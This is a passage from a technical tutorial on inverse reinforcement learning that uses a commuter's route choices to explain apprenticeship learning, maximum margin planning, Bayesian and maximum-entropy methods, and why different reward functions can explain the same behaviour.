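rounds, where k is the number of features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the distance from the demonstrator's totals at which the algorithm may stop. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. Halving ε multiplies the limit by slightly more than four, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by more than 100.

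Syed and Schapire later lowered the limit on the number of rounds by roughly a factor of k. Their method, as Zahavy and colleagues describe it, treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses weights under which the learner scores badly and the other responds with the best policy for those weights. Zahavy and colleagues added "away steps" to the projection version, which reduce the share of policies that are no longer useful in the mixture. The number of rounds then grows only with log(1/ε), so each further tenfold cut in the error takes about the same number of extra rounds.

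The second theorem is about how many recordings the observer needs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy scores no more than ε below the demonstrator on the demonstrator's own reward, provided that the number of recordings m is at least

(2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

With 64 features, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and an acceptable shortfall of 10 out of a largest possible total of 100, the formula requires about 100,000 recordings. That number covers the worst case, and Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer in their experiments.

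It may seem odd that they can guarantee a good score on a reward that nobody knows. The reason is that the policy's score is w·μ, so two policies with nearly the same totals have nearly the same score under any weights of limited size. If w* stands for the demonstrator's true weights, and their absolute values add up to at most 1, then

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The demonstrator doesn't have to act optimally. If the true reward isn't quite a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest difference between the two.

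This argument doesn't depend on the weights that the algorithm found. The algorithm uses them only to search for a policy with the right totals, so Abbeel and Ng guarantee nothing about the weights themselves. In the route example, the final weights make a turn 4.3 times as bad as a minute. If the scenic detour took 25 minutes instead of 30, the same algorithm would find a ratio of 2.7, even though the driver would behave the same way and never take either version of the detour. The driver's choice of the motorway over the back road shows only that the ratio is at least 1.

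The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose the motorway closes and the driver has to choose between the back road and a new road that takes 27 minutes with one turn. An observer with the first ratio predicts the new road, and one with the second predicts the back road. Both observers would have passed every test on the old roads. The guarantee therefore does not cover situations that nobody has demonstrated, and using the reward in such situations is one of the main reasons for inferring it.

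### A grid and five ways of driving

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks. Each block had one feature, which recorded whether the agent was in it, and a 10% chance of carrying a reward of random size. The projection version approached the demonstrator's totals slightly faster than the quadratic programme did. When the researchers gave the algorithm the locations of the rewards but not their sizes, it needed fewer recordings.

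They also compared it with two programs that learned one rule for each block. One always took the demonstrator's most frequent action in that block, and the other chose each action as often as the demonstrator had there. With few recordings, both did better than copying square by square, but they never reached the demonstrator's performance, however many recordings they had. The best action depends on where in the block the agent is, and a single rule per block could not capture that. A short list of rewards was enough because a planner used it to work out the action for each square.

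In the driving experiment, the researchers ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on each two-minute recording, which was sampled ten times a second, and then picked a policy by looking at the results. The collision figures below are feature totals, rescaled so that 1 would mean colliding all the time.

| Style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
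| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, swerves off the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Right verge, returns to the road to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignores other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

The learned policies reproduced all five styles. The demonstrators in the last two rows collided equally often, but one went out of the way to collide and the other merely stayed in lane. The algorithm gave the first a weight more than eleven times as large because it took into account what else each driver could have done.

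The indifferent driver's positive weight on collisions is tiny next to the 0.8126 for the middle lane, so it would rarely affect a decision. The difference between the algorithm's weights for the left lane (−0.2765) and the right lane (−0.5099) is more worrying, because this driver spent the whole two minutes in the middle lane and nothing in the style favoured left over right. Someone reading these weights as a description of the driver would conclude that the driver dislikes the right lane almost twice as much as the left. If the middle lane closed, a planner with these weights would tend to move left.

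### Maximum margin planning

Abbeel and Ng matched totals in one environment. A robot that has to cross open country needs weights that work on maps it has never seen. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) trained on examples that each had their own map, start, goal and demonstrated path. They looked for one set of weights that would make a planner choose the demonstrated path on every map.

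They also changed the margin. A path that strays from the demonstrated one for a few metres is a small mistake, while one that goes through a building is a large one, so it makes little sense to ask for the same margin over both. For each example i, they require

w·f(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w·f(y) + L(y) for every other path y

where yᵢ is the demonstrated path, f gives a path's feature totals, and the *loss* L(y) measures how far y departs from the demonstration. The simplest loss counts the places that the planner visits and the demonstrator did not. The *slack* ζᵢ is the amount by which an example may miss its margin. Among all the weights, the method chooses those that best combine small size with little slack.

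To train the weights, the algorithm runs the planner on each map with an extra reward for places that add to the loss. This finds the strongest rival to the demonstrator's path, one that has both a high score and a high loss. The algorithm then lowers the weights on features that the rival path has more of than the demonstrator's, raises the others, and repeats. The method works with any fast route planner, so it can handle maps too large for a general-purpose quadratic programme.

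In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues used features from the colours of a satellite image and gave the algorithm a single example path. In another part of the image, the planner kept to roads if the example had followed a road, and chose routes under trees if the example had stayed under trees. In a second experiment, which used laser measurements from a helicopter, the learned paths often matched a teacher's in a region held back from training. The paths that didn't match still avoided buildings and grass.

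The second experiment also tested two alternatives to maximum margin planning. One was a classifier that predicted the next move directly. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, but it produced poor paths. Even at 85%, it would get ten moves in a row right only about one time in five if the errors were independent. The other method learned costs from regions that a person had labelled as low, medium or high cost. That person had already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning, and the resulting costs looked reasonable, but they led to significantly worse paths. People may find it easier to demonstrate a good route than to assign costs to terrain.

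Ratliff and colleagues want a planner that behaves like the teacher, and they use the reward as a convenient way to represent that behaviour. They don't claim that a true reward exists. Their weights also depend on the loss, which the designer chooses, so a designer with a different idea of what counts as a bad mistake could get different weights from the same demonstrations.

### When no weights make the demonstrator best

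All these methods have trouble with an inconsistent demonstrator. Suppose the driver takes the motorway four days a week and the back road on the fifth, in the same conditions. Both choices are optimal only if the two roads tie, which leaves no margin between them. If the motorway is better, the driver made a mistake on the fifth day.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can still match the average totals by mixing the two roads in the same proportions. But no single set of weights makes the driver prefer the motorway and also explains the fifth day. Maximum margin planning uses slack to absorb the exception. If the loss for the wrong road is 1, the penalty on slack is proportional to its size, and the penalty on large weights is small, the fitted weights put the motorway ahead by exactly 1. They would do the same for a driver who took the motorway every day. The fifth day leaves no trace in the weights,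 although it is good evidence that the driver finds the two roads nearly equal. (Squaring the slack, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their experiments, lowers the lead to 0.6.)

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues argue in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that this situation is common, because people make mistakes and respond to things that the observer's states leave out, which makes sensible behaviour look inconsistent. Their data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They tested maximum margin planning on 7,403 trips held out of training. Given the start and end of each trip, it predicted routes that shared 75.3% of their distance with the real ones. For 46.6% of the trips, at least 90% of the distance matched.

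Predicting the fastest route from the speed of each road achieved 72.4% and 43.1%. Learning the drivers' preferences from about 1,850 training trips improved the predictions by about three percentage points. The margin method also gave only one route for each trip, with no estimate of how likely the driver was to take another.

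## Choosing weights when the demonstrator is inconsistent

A driver who takes the motorway four days a week and the back road on the fifth breaks the rule that a demonstrator always picks the best action. Probabilistic methods use a looser rule, under which better actions are more likely but not certain. Most of them rely on *softmax choice*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

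P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. The demonstrator is equally likely to choose either of two actions with equal values. If one action's value is higher by 1, the demonstrator is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it as the other.

The fifth day now affects the weights. Let a minute cost m and a turn cost c. The motorway takes 20 minutes on average with one turn, and the back road takes 17 minutes with four turns, so the motorway's value is higher by

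(−20m − c) − (−17m − 4c) = 3(c − m)

A driver who takes the motorway on 80% of trips chooses it four times as often as the back road. Therefore exp(3(c − m)) = 4, and c − m = ln(4)/3, or about 0.46. The margin methods could show only that c is at least as large as m.

A driver who took the motorway on 95% of trips would have a difference of 0.98, and one who split trips evenly would have a difference of zero. A driver who never took the back road would have an infinite difference, so the observer still has to limit the size of the weights when the demonstrator is perfectly consistent.

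The result is one equation with two unknowns. If m is 0.1, then c is 0.56, and a turn is as bad as 5.6 minutes. If m is 1, then c is 1.46, and a turn is as bad as about a minute and a half. Both pairs predict the motorway on 80% of trips, so observing more trips on the same two roads would not help us choose between them.

In the earlier examples the observer could set m to 1, because doubling all the weights never changed which road was best. Under softmax choice, however, doubling both weights raises the motorway's share from 80% to 94%. The size of the weights therefore reflects how consistent the driver is, and setting m to 1 is an assumption about that consistency. Some versions of the formula divide every value by a *temperature*, which is higher for a more erratic demonstrator. But an observer cannot separate the temperature from the scale of the reward by watching behaviour, as van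 der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Researchers usually set the temperature to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that behaviour usually contains too little information to identify a single reward function. In their example, the demonstrator keeps choosing an action that leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any of the three would explain this choice.

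Their method starts with a *prior*, the probability that the observer gives to each possible reward before seeing any behaviour. The *likelihood* is how probable the recorded actions would be if that reward were the true one. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the *posterior*:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

Ramachandran and Amir use a softmax likelihood, in which the probability of choosing action a in state s is proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)). Q* is the value of an action if the demonstrator chooses perfectly from then on, and α is the observer's confidence in the demonstrator. At α = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as α grows the demonstrator comes closer to always choosing the best one. They also assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time, so the observer can multiply the probabilities of the separate actions.

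Suppose the observer sets both m and α to 1 for the driver and starts with five equally probable penalties for a turn. The last two columns show the posterior after one and four working weeks if the driver takes the motorway on 80% of days.

| Cost of a turn | Chance of choosing the motorway | After 5 days | After 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 20.1% | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 52.5% | 93.1% |
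| 2 | 95% | 25.2% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

Suppose the motorway closes, and the driver must choose between the back road and a new road that takes 22 minutes with one turn. The new road is better if the driver's weight on a turn is more than 5/3. An observer who kept only the most probable weight, 1.5, would conclude that the back road is better for this driver. The full posterior after the first week gives a 27% chance that this is wrong, which might be a good reason to ask the driver.

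This spread doesn't include uncertainty about α. With α = 0.1, the cost that best fits the same trips is 5.6 instead of 1.46, which is another case of the earlier problem of two unknowns. After 20 days, the observer in the table is nearly certain of a cost that depends on a guess about how erratic the driver is. A prior on α would widen the posterior to reflect that uncertainty.

The prior can also encode knowledge about the task. If most states probably have negligible rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. For an adventure game set in a dungeon, they used a prior under which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, since a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure. They also proved that Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior if the demonstrator's policy is optimal and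 fully known. The penalty λ in that method, which favours simple answers, is therefore equivalent to a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero.

The most probable reward can be a poor summary of a posterior with several separate peaks, so Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average reward. They proved that the best policy for the average reward has the smallest expected loss. This is because any fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. The average is less useful for describing the demonstrator. In the example with three states, it would give each state a moderate reward, although each explanation had a high reward in only one.

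With many states, the observer can't list every possible reward as the table does. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the possible rewards. At each step it tries a small change to the current reward. It always accepts the change if the new reward is more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new reward's posterior probability to the old one's. In the long run the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the rewards visited approaches the posterior mean. To save computation, PolicyWalk keeps the best policy for the current reward and plans again only when a change makes some other action better than the one the policy chooses.

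The Bayesian method was tested on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two imperfect demonstrators. One had stopped learning before reaching the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method's estimated rewards were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies were better.

Sampling still takes a lot of computation. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian methods only in fairly simple settings, such as small problems with discrete states. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) made each step much simpler to compute by sampling values instead of rewards. The method handled larger problems better than PolicyWalk and also works with continuous states.

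### Maximum entropy

Instead of a distribution over rewards, Ziebart and colleagues looked for a distribution over the paths a demonstrator might take. They required its average feature totals to match the demonstrated ones:

Σ P(path) f(path) = f̄

Here f(path) is the list of feature totals along a path, and f̄ is its average over the recorded paths. Many distributions usually meet this requirement.

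Suppose a driver has three routes, with one, two and three turns, and averages 1.5 turns per trip. The observer knows only this average. These are three of the distributions that fit:

| One turn | Two turns | Three turns | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.56 |
| 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 0.90 |

*Entropy*, −Σ P log P, measures how uncertain the outcome is under a distribution. The first row implies that the driver never takes the route with three turns, and the second row implies that the driver never takes the route with two. Neither follows from an average of 1.5 turns. The third row has the highest entropy of any distribution with this average, and Ziebart and colleagues would choose it because it implies no preference beyond what the average requires.

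To find this distribution in general, the observer attaches a multiplier to each constraint: w for the feature totals, and η for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each path's probability is zero:

−log P(path) − 1 + w·f(path) + η = 0

Rearranging gives

P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all paths. The multipliers w play the part of reward weights, and the formula is softmax choice applied to whole paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely. In the example w is −0.83, so each extra turn makes a route 0.43 times as likely.

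The observer can reach the same weights by asking which ones make the recorded paths most probable. The average log-probability of those paths is w·f̄ − log Z(w), and its gradient is

f̄ − Σ P(path) f(path)

The gradient is the demonstrated totals minus the totals expected under the current weights. If the demonstrator collects less of a feature than expected, that feature's weight should fall. With a weight of zero in the example, the three routes are equally likely and the expected number of turns is 2. The gradient is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and a step of that size lowers the weight to −0.5. The expected number of turns is then 1.68, so the next step lowers the weight to −0.68, and the steps get smaller as the weight approaches −0.83.

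When each action has only one possible outcome, this log-probability has no local maximum below its highest value, so repeatedly adjusting the weights to increase it leads to the best fit. At the best fit, the model's expected feature totals match the demonstrator's, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee still holds without their mixture of separate policies. The method can also fit the weights of a more complicated function than a weighted sum, such as a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that the entropy argument no longer justifies the method in that case, but that the method still seems to work well.

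### The backward and forward passes

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all soon becomes impossible. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by making two passes through the states. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 share a road from A to a second junction, where they split, and route 3 takes a different road from A.

The backward pass starts at B with Z = 1 and works towards A. At each state, the observer multiplies the exponential of each action's reward by the Z of the state that action leads to, then adds these products to get the Z of the current state. If each of the three routes has a total reward of v, then Z at A is 3exp(v), and the shared road contributes 2exp(v). An action's probability is its share of Z, so the driver takes the shared road with probability 2/3.

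The forward pass starts with a probability of 1 at A and divides it among the roads in these proportions. The second junction receives 2/3 and splits it evenly, so each route has a probability of 1/3. Adding up the probability that passes through each state gives that state's expected number of visits. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over states gives the expected feature totals for the gradient.

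Ramachandran and Amir's formula gives a different answer. At A, it compares the best route that can follow each action. Both roads lead to an equally good route, so each gets 50%. The two routes that share a road split its 50%, so they get 25% each, while route 3 gets 50%. The probabilities can change for the return trip from B to A, because the routes separate at different places. Ziebart and colleagues object that the best path may not be the most probable one under this rule. The general problem is called label bias. It arises because probability is divided separately at each junction, so paths with fewer branches along the way get more than their share.

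Giving each route a third of the trips seems more realistic if routes 1 and 2 are separate roads for most of the way. If they differ only in which side of a car park they pass, a driver would probably treat them as one option and split trips evenly between it and the third route. Economists call this the red bus, blue bus problem, because painting half the buses a new colour shouldn't make people more likely to travel by bus. On the Pittsburgh taxi trips, maximum entropy predicted routes slightly better than the action-by-action rule.

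### When part of the path is luck

In these examples the driver's choices determine the whole path. When jams are possible, the path also depends on chance. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues approximated the probability of such a path as proportional to exp(w·f(path)) times the probability of the chance events along it.

In the motorway example, if each minute carries a penalty of 0.1, a 15-minute trip without a jam gets a factor of 0.8 × exp(−1.5) = 0.179, and a 40-minute trip with a jam gets 0.2 × exp(−4) = 0.004. The formula therefore predicts jams on only 2% of motorway trips instead of 20%, as if the driver had some control over the traffic. It treats the motorway as a 17-minute trip, although the average is 20 minutes. An observer who saw the driver choose the motorway on 80% of trips would then estimate the penalty for a turn as 0.46 instead of 0.56.

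The distortion gets worse as the stakes rise. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 100 loses only ln(100), or 4.6, from its reward, however bad the other 99 outcomes are, so a large enough reward always makes up for the loss. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that a demonstrator who followed this rule might take extreme risks for any chance of a high reward. An observer who assumes the rule will misread people who don't follow it.

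In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) properly derived the 2008 formula. They showed that, among the distributions that match the demonstrator's feature totals, the formula gives the one closest to what the transition model alone would produce. They also found that the published algorithms computed the gradient only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed, and their exact version recovered rewards more accurately. But it uses the same formula, so it still overestimates the probability of favorable chance outcomes.

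Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, dealt with the optimism. A driver doesn't know about a jam before choosing a road, so the jam can't influence the choice. They therefore maximised the *causal entropy*, which adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what the demonstrator knows at the time. The transition model supplies the chances of everything else, and the observer leaves these as they are. The solution has three parts, given here with discounting:

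Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first two are the *soft Bellman equations*. They differ from the ordinary Bellman equations only in the second line, where the ordinary V is the highest Q. The soft V lies between the highest Q and the highest Q plus the logarithm of the number of actions. The average over chance events now comes before the exponential, so a small chance of a good outcome is weighted only by its actual probability.

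For example, suppose each minute lowers a trip's value by 0.1 and each turn lowers it by 0.5, and suppose again that the motorway has an exit. In a jam, if the driver stays on, the whole trip takes 40 minutes and has one turn, so its value is −4.5. If the driver leaves, it takes 35 minutes and has four turns, so its value is −5.5. The driver stays 73% of the time, and the soft value of being in a jam is log(exp(−4.5) + exp(−5.5)) = −4.19. Without a jam, the trip's value is −2. The motorway's value is therefore 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−4.19) = −2.44. The back road's value is −3.7, so the driver chooses the motorway on 78% of trips.

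When each action has only one possible outcome, the causal version agrees with the original and gives each of the three routes a probability of one third. If the observer knows only the transition model and the demonstrated totals, no forecast has a better worst-case score than the causal version's, where the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal version on a simulated helicopter. They added noise to the actions of a controller designed for hovering and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. No cost function made these flights optimal, and the controller from maximum margin planning performed poorly. A controller optimized for the costs recovered by the causal method did at least as well as the noisy flights on the original costs, and often better. The noise in this test was random, which suits the method,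 but a demonstrator who always makes the same mistake is a harder case.

### The same formulas in economics

Rust's model of the bus engines leads to the same equations from a different starting point. Rust assumes that the decision-maker always chooses the best action, but that the reward for each action includes a term ε(a) that the observer cannot see. The driver therefore picks the road with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). For example, a driver might take the back road to stop at a shop there, and would seem inconsistent to an observer who doesn't know about the shop.

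Rust supposed that these hidden terms are independent and follow a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. Kang gives a short proof that this produces softmax choice. If G is a Gumbel variable centred on Q, the probability that G is at most x is exp(−exp(−(x − Q))). The probability that all the options are at most x is the product of such terms:

exp(−exp(−x) Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)))

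This is another Gumbel distribution, centred on log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)), which is the soft V. (The average of a Gumbel variable is slightly above its centre, so we subtract a constant from the hidden terms to make their average zero.) A similar calculation shows that the driver picks each action with its softmax probability, a formula economists call multinomial logit.

The entropy also has a counterpart in Rust's model. When someone chooses an action that has probability P, that action's hidden term averages −log P. For a driver who takes the motorway on 80% of trips and back roads on the rest, the average is 0.22 on motorway trips and 1.61 on back-road trips. The overall average is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50, which is the entropy of an 80/20 split.

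As Kang notes, recordings of states and actions cannot distinguish the two models, which have the same weights and make the same predictions. But in one model the driver took the back road by mistake, and in the other for a good reason, so the models lead to opposite advice for anyone who wants to help. Suppose a navigation program sends the driver down the motorway every day. If the trips on the back road were mistakes, each one lost the driver ln(4) = 1.39 units of value, and preventing them gains 0.28 per trip on average. If the driver had a good reason each time, the program loses the driver 0.22 per trip.

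Ramachandran and Amir treat inconsistency as error. By using Q*, they also assume that the demonstrator expects to make no errors later, although the observer expects some. The causal entropy model avoids this mismatch, but taken literally it describes someone who values randomness for its own sake. Rawat and Rust doubt that people value randomness this way. They mention Matějka and McKay's alternative explanation, that people choose partly at random because finding out which option is better takes effort.

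Rust's model also assumes that the hidden reasons are independent from one trip to the next. A driver who takes the back road every Friday to collect a child breaks this assumption. If the observer adds the day of the week to the state, the apparent noise may disappear.

### How quickly the estimates improve

The typical error in the estimate of c − m is about 0.08 with 100 recorded trips and about 0.04 with 400. The squared error therefore falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trips, as statisticians would expect for a simple choice between two options. Until recently, the guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning were weaker than this 1/n rate.

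Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the 1/n rate, where n is the number of recordings, holds for entropy-based methods in general when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The rate applies to both the squared error in the weights and the avoidable part of the mismatch between predicted and actual behaviour. Earlier bounds shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them took four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. They also proved that no method can do much better if each action has only one possible outcome and the model of the demonstrator is correct. If the model is wrong, the estimate still approaches the best-fitting weights at the 1/n rate, but those weights may not describe anything the demonstrator cares about.

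Their measure of error counts a mistake more heavily the more it changes behaviour. Some changes to the weights have no effect on behaviour, and the theorem has to exclude these. For example, when there are only two roads, raising m and c by the same amount leaves behaviour unchanged.

Chance events cause another difficulty. A driver may meet more jams than usual while the observer is recording. Weights chosen to match the recorded totals will also fit this bad luck, but weights chosen to maximise the probability of the driver's choices will not. The two approaches agree if the observer has unlimited data or if each action has only one possible outcome. Otherwise, matching totals is easier to compute but may need more recordings. Maximising the probability of the choices is harder because the search can stop at weights that are better than all nearby weights but not the best overall. Schlaginhaufen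 and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both fast to compute and as accurate as the data allow.

Flexible models such as neural networks can fit complicated behaviour, but their errors are hard to quantify. Van der Laan and colleagues developed corrections that allow valid confidence intervals even when the observer uses such models. These intervals can be calculated for quantities such as how well off the demonstrator would be if some actions were no longer available. They require large samples and assume that the demonstrator's choices follow a softmax rule.

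Computation has also become faster. Rawat and Rust describe a method by Oğuz and Bray (2026) that rewrites the Bellman equation to avoid solving the whole planning problem for each trial set of weights. Oğuz and Bray report that it makes estimation up to 1,000 times faster. Another method, GLADIUS, by Kang and colleagues (2025), needs no explicit transition model. One neural network learns the value of each action, and a second uses the recorded transitions to learn the average value of what comes next. Subtracting the discounted second value from the first gives the reward. Kang and colleagues proved that the method approaches the best solution as the observer adds computation and data. The method works only if the observer already knows the reward for one action in every state.

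## Why different weights can explain the same behaviour

Very different weights can explain why a driver takes the motorway on 80% of trips, and observing more trips on the same two roads would not show which weights are the driver's. A reward is *identifiable* if enough observed behaviour would determine it uniquely, and this driver's reward is not. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the demonstrator's policy and the transition model exactly.

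### Zero, scale and constants

If the demonstrator always takes a best action, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, and doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. If the demonstrator instead follows a softmax choice rule, a reward of zero everywhere predicts that a driver will split trips evenly between the two roads, so an uneven split rules it out. The observer still can't separate the scale of the rewards from the temperature, because doubling both leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

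The observer can also add the same number to every reward without changing the behaviour it predicts. If every minute of the driver's life became better by 5, the driver would have no reason to act differently. The bonus has to continue after the driver arrives, because otherwise the driver would have a reason to take a longer route. The zero point of an inferred reward therefore has no meaning. A state with an inferred reward of −2 might be one that the demonstrator enjoys, but less than the others.

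### Potential shaping

Suppose someone walks from one place to another. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this person may like the second place or dislike the first. *Potential shaping* is the general form of this ambiguity. The observer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by the difference in scores:

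R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The scores can be any numbers. For example, the strange reward for lay-bys, which had no effect at a discount factor of 0.99, comes from a potential of 1,000 in the lay-by and zero elsewhere. The reward is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 for pulling in and −1,000 for leaving.

To see why shaping never changes the best policy, add up the extra reward along any sequence of states:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

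The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and so does every later term except the last. Discounting shrinks the last term to zero if the scores are bounded, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore changes in value by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. Kang gives a short proof for softmax choice. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between those values.

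If future rewards aren't discounted, a chess player who cares only about winning makes the same moves as one who also gains nine points for getting a queen and loses them when the queen is captured or the game ends. An observer who sees only the moves can't tell whether the player has come to want queens for their own sake.

For a demonstrator who follows the softmax rule at a known temperature, there is no other ambiguity. The economists Magnac and Thesmar proved this in 2002, according to Kang, and Cao and colleagues proved it for Markov decision processes with an explicit formula. The observer can choose any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward then produces both those values and the observed policy:

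R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Counting the unknowns also shows that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The 100 missing numbers are the values of the states. An action's appeal combines the immediate reward with the rewards the demonstrator expects later, and behaviour shows only how these totals compare between actions.

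### A perfect fit with no look-ahead

If the observer sets every v(s) to zero, the formula becomes

R(s, a) = log π(a | s)

For the driver, this reward is −0.22 for choosing the motorway and −1.61 for choosing the back road. The soft value of any state under this reward is the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities, which is log 1 = 0. Since every future state has a value of zero, looking ahead doesn't affect the planner's choice. The planner applies the softmax rule to the two immediate rewards and takes the motorway on exactly 80% of trips.

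Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator and note that it fits the observed behaviour perfectly. van der Laan and colleagues show that it is the true reward after potential shaping, with the demonstrator's own soft value as the potential. The reward for a choice now includes everything the driver expected to follow from it, and no longer has separate terms for minutes, turns and jams. For a demonstrator who always takes the best action, the counterpart is a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator did and 0 for everything else.

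Using the log-probabilities as the reward would fit the observed trips, and predict new trips on the same roads, as well as any other reward. So neither a perfect fit nor accurate prediction on those roads is evidence that the observer has found the demonstrator's preferences.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that if the candidate rewards are the logarithms of a set of policies, fitting the reward is the same problem as copying the policy, however much data the observer has. A large neural network that takes in the state and the action may be flexible enough to learn such a reward, in which case inverse reinforcement learning only imitates the person's behaviour. Limiting the reward to a short list of features usually prevents this, but a feature that records the action itself, such as "chose the motorway", would again allow a reward that only restates the policy.

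### When the ambiguity matters

The table compares three rewards that fit the driver's behaviour equally well. The last two columns show the share of trips on the motorway, both with today's traffic and with roadworks that raise the probability of a jam from 0.2 to 0.4.

| Reward | Value of motorway | Value of back road | Motorway share, today | Motorway share, roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute costs 0.1, turn costs 0.56 | −2.56 | −3.95 | 80% | 71% |
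| Minute costs 1, turn costs 1.46 | −21.46 | −22.85 | 80% | 3% |
| Logarithm of the policy | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% | 80% |

In today's traffic, the motorway is better by 1.39 under all three rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues prove more generally that the difference in expected reward between any two policies is the same under every reward that fits the demonstrator's softmax behaviour, as long as the transition model and discount factor stay the same. An observer can therefore use log π in place of the true reward to calculate how much better one fixed policy is than another for the demonstrator. Log π is also enough to predict what the demonstrator would do if some actions were no longer available.

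With roadworks, the predictions range from 3% to 80%. The second row differs from the first by an extra 0.9 in the penalty for each minute and each turn. Today the minutes and turns on each road add up to 21, so the change adds 18.9 to both roads' penalties and the difference between them stays the same. With roadworks the motorway's total rises to 26 while the back road's is still 21, so the same change adds 4.5 more to the motorway's penalty than to the back road's.

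If the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) used the state that actually followed, the proof above would hold under any transition model, even if traffic changed. But a reward that depends only on the current state and action can include only the average of Φ(s′), calculated under the old traffic conditions. This is why Rawat and Rust warn that rewards that are indistinguishable in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another.

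Whether ambiguity is a problem depends on what the observer wants to do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups rewards together when a source of data cannot distinguish between them. An observer who only wants an optimal policy needs a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, so confusing the true reward with another that shares its optimal policies does no harm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to compare demonstrations with other sources, such as people's judgments about which of two trajectories is better. A source is good enough for a task if every reward consistent with its data leads to the same result on that task.

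### A second junction

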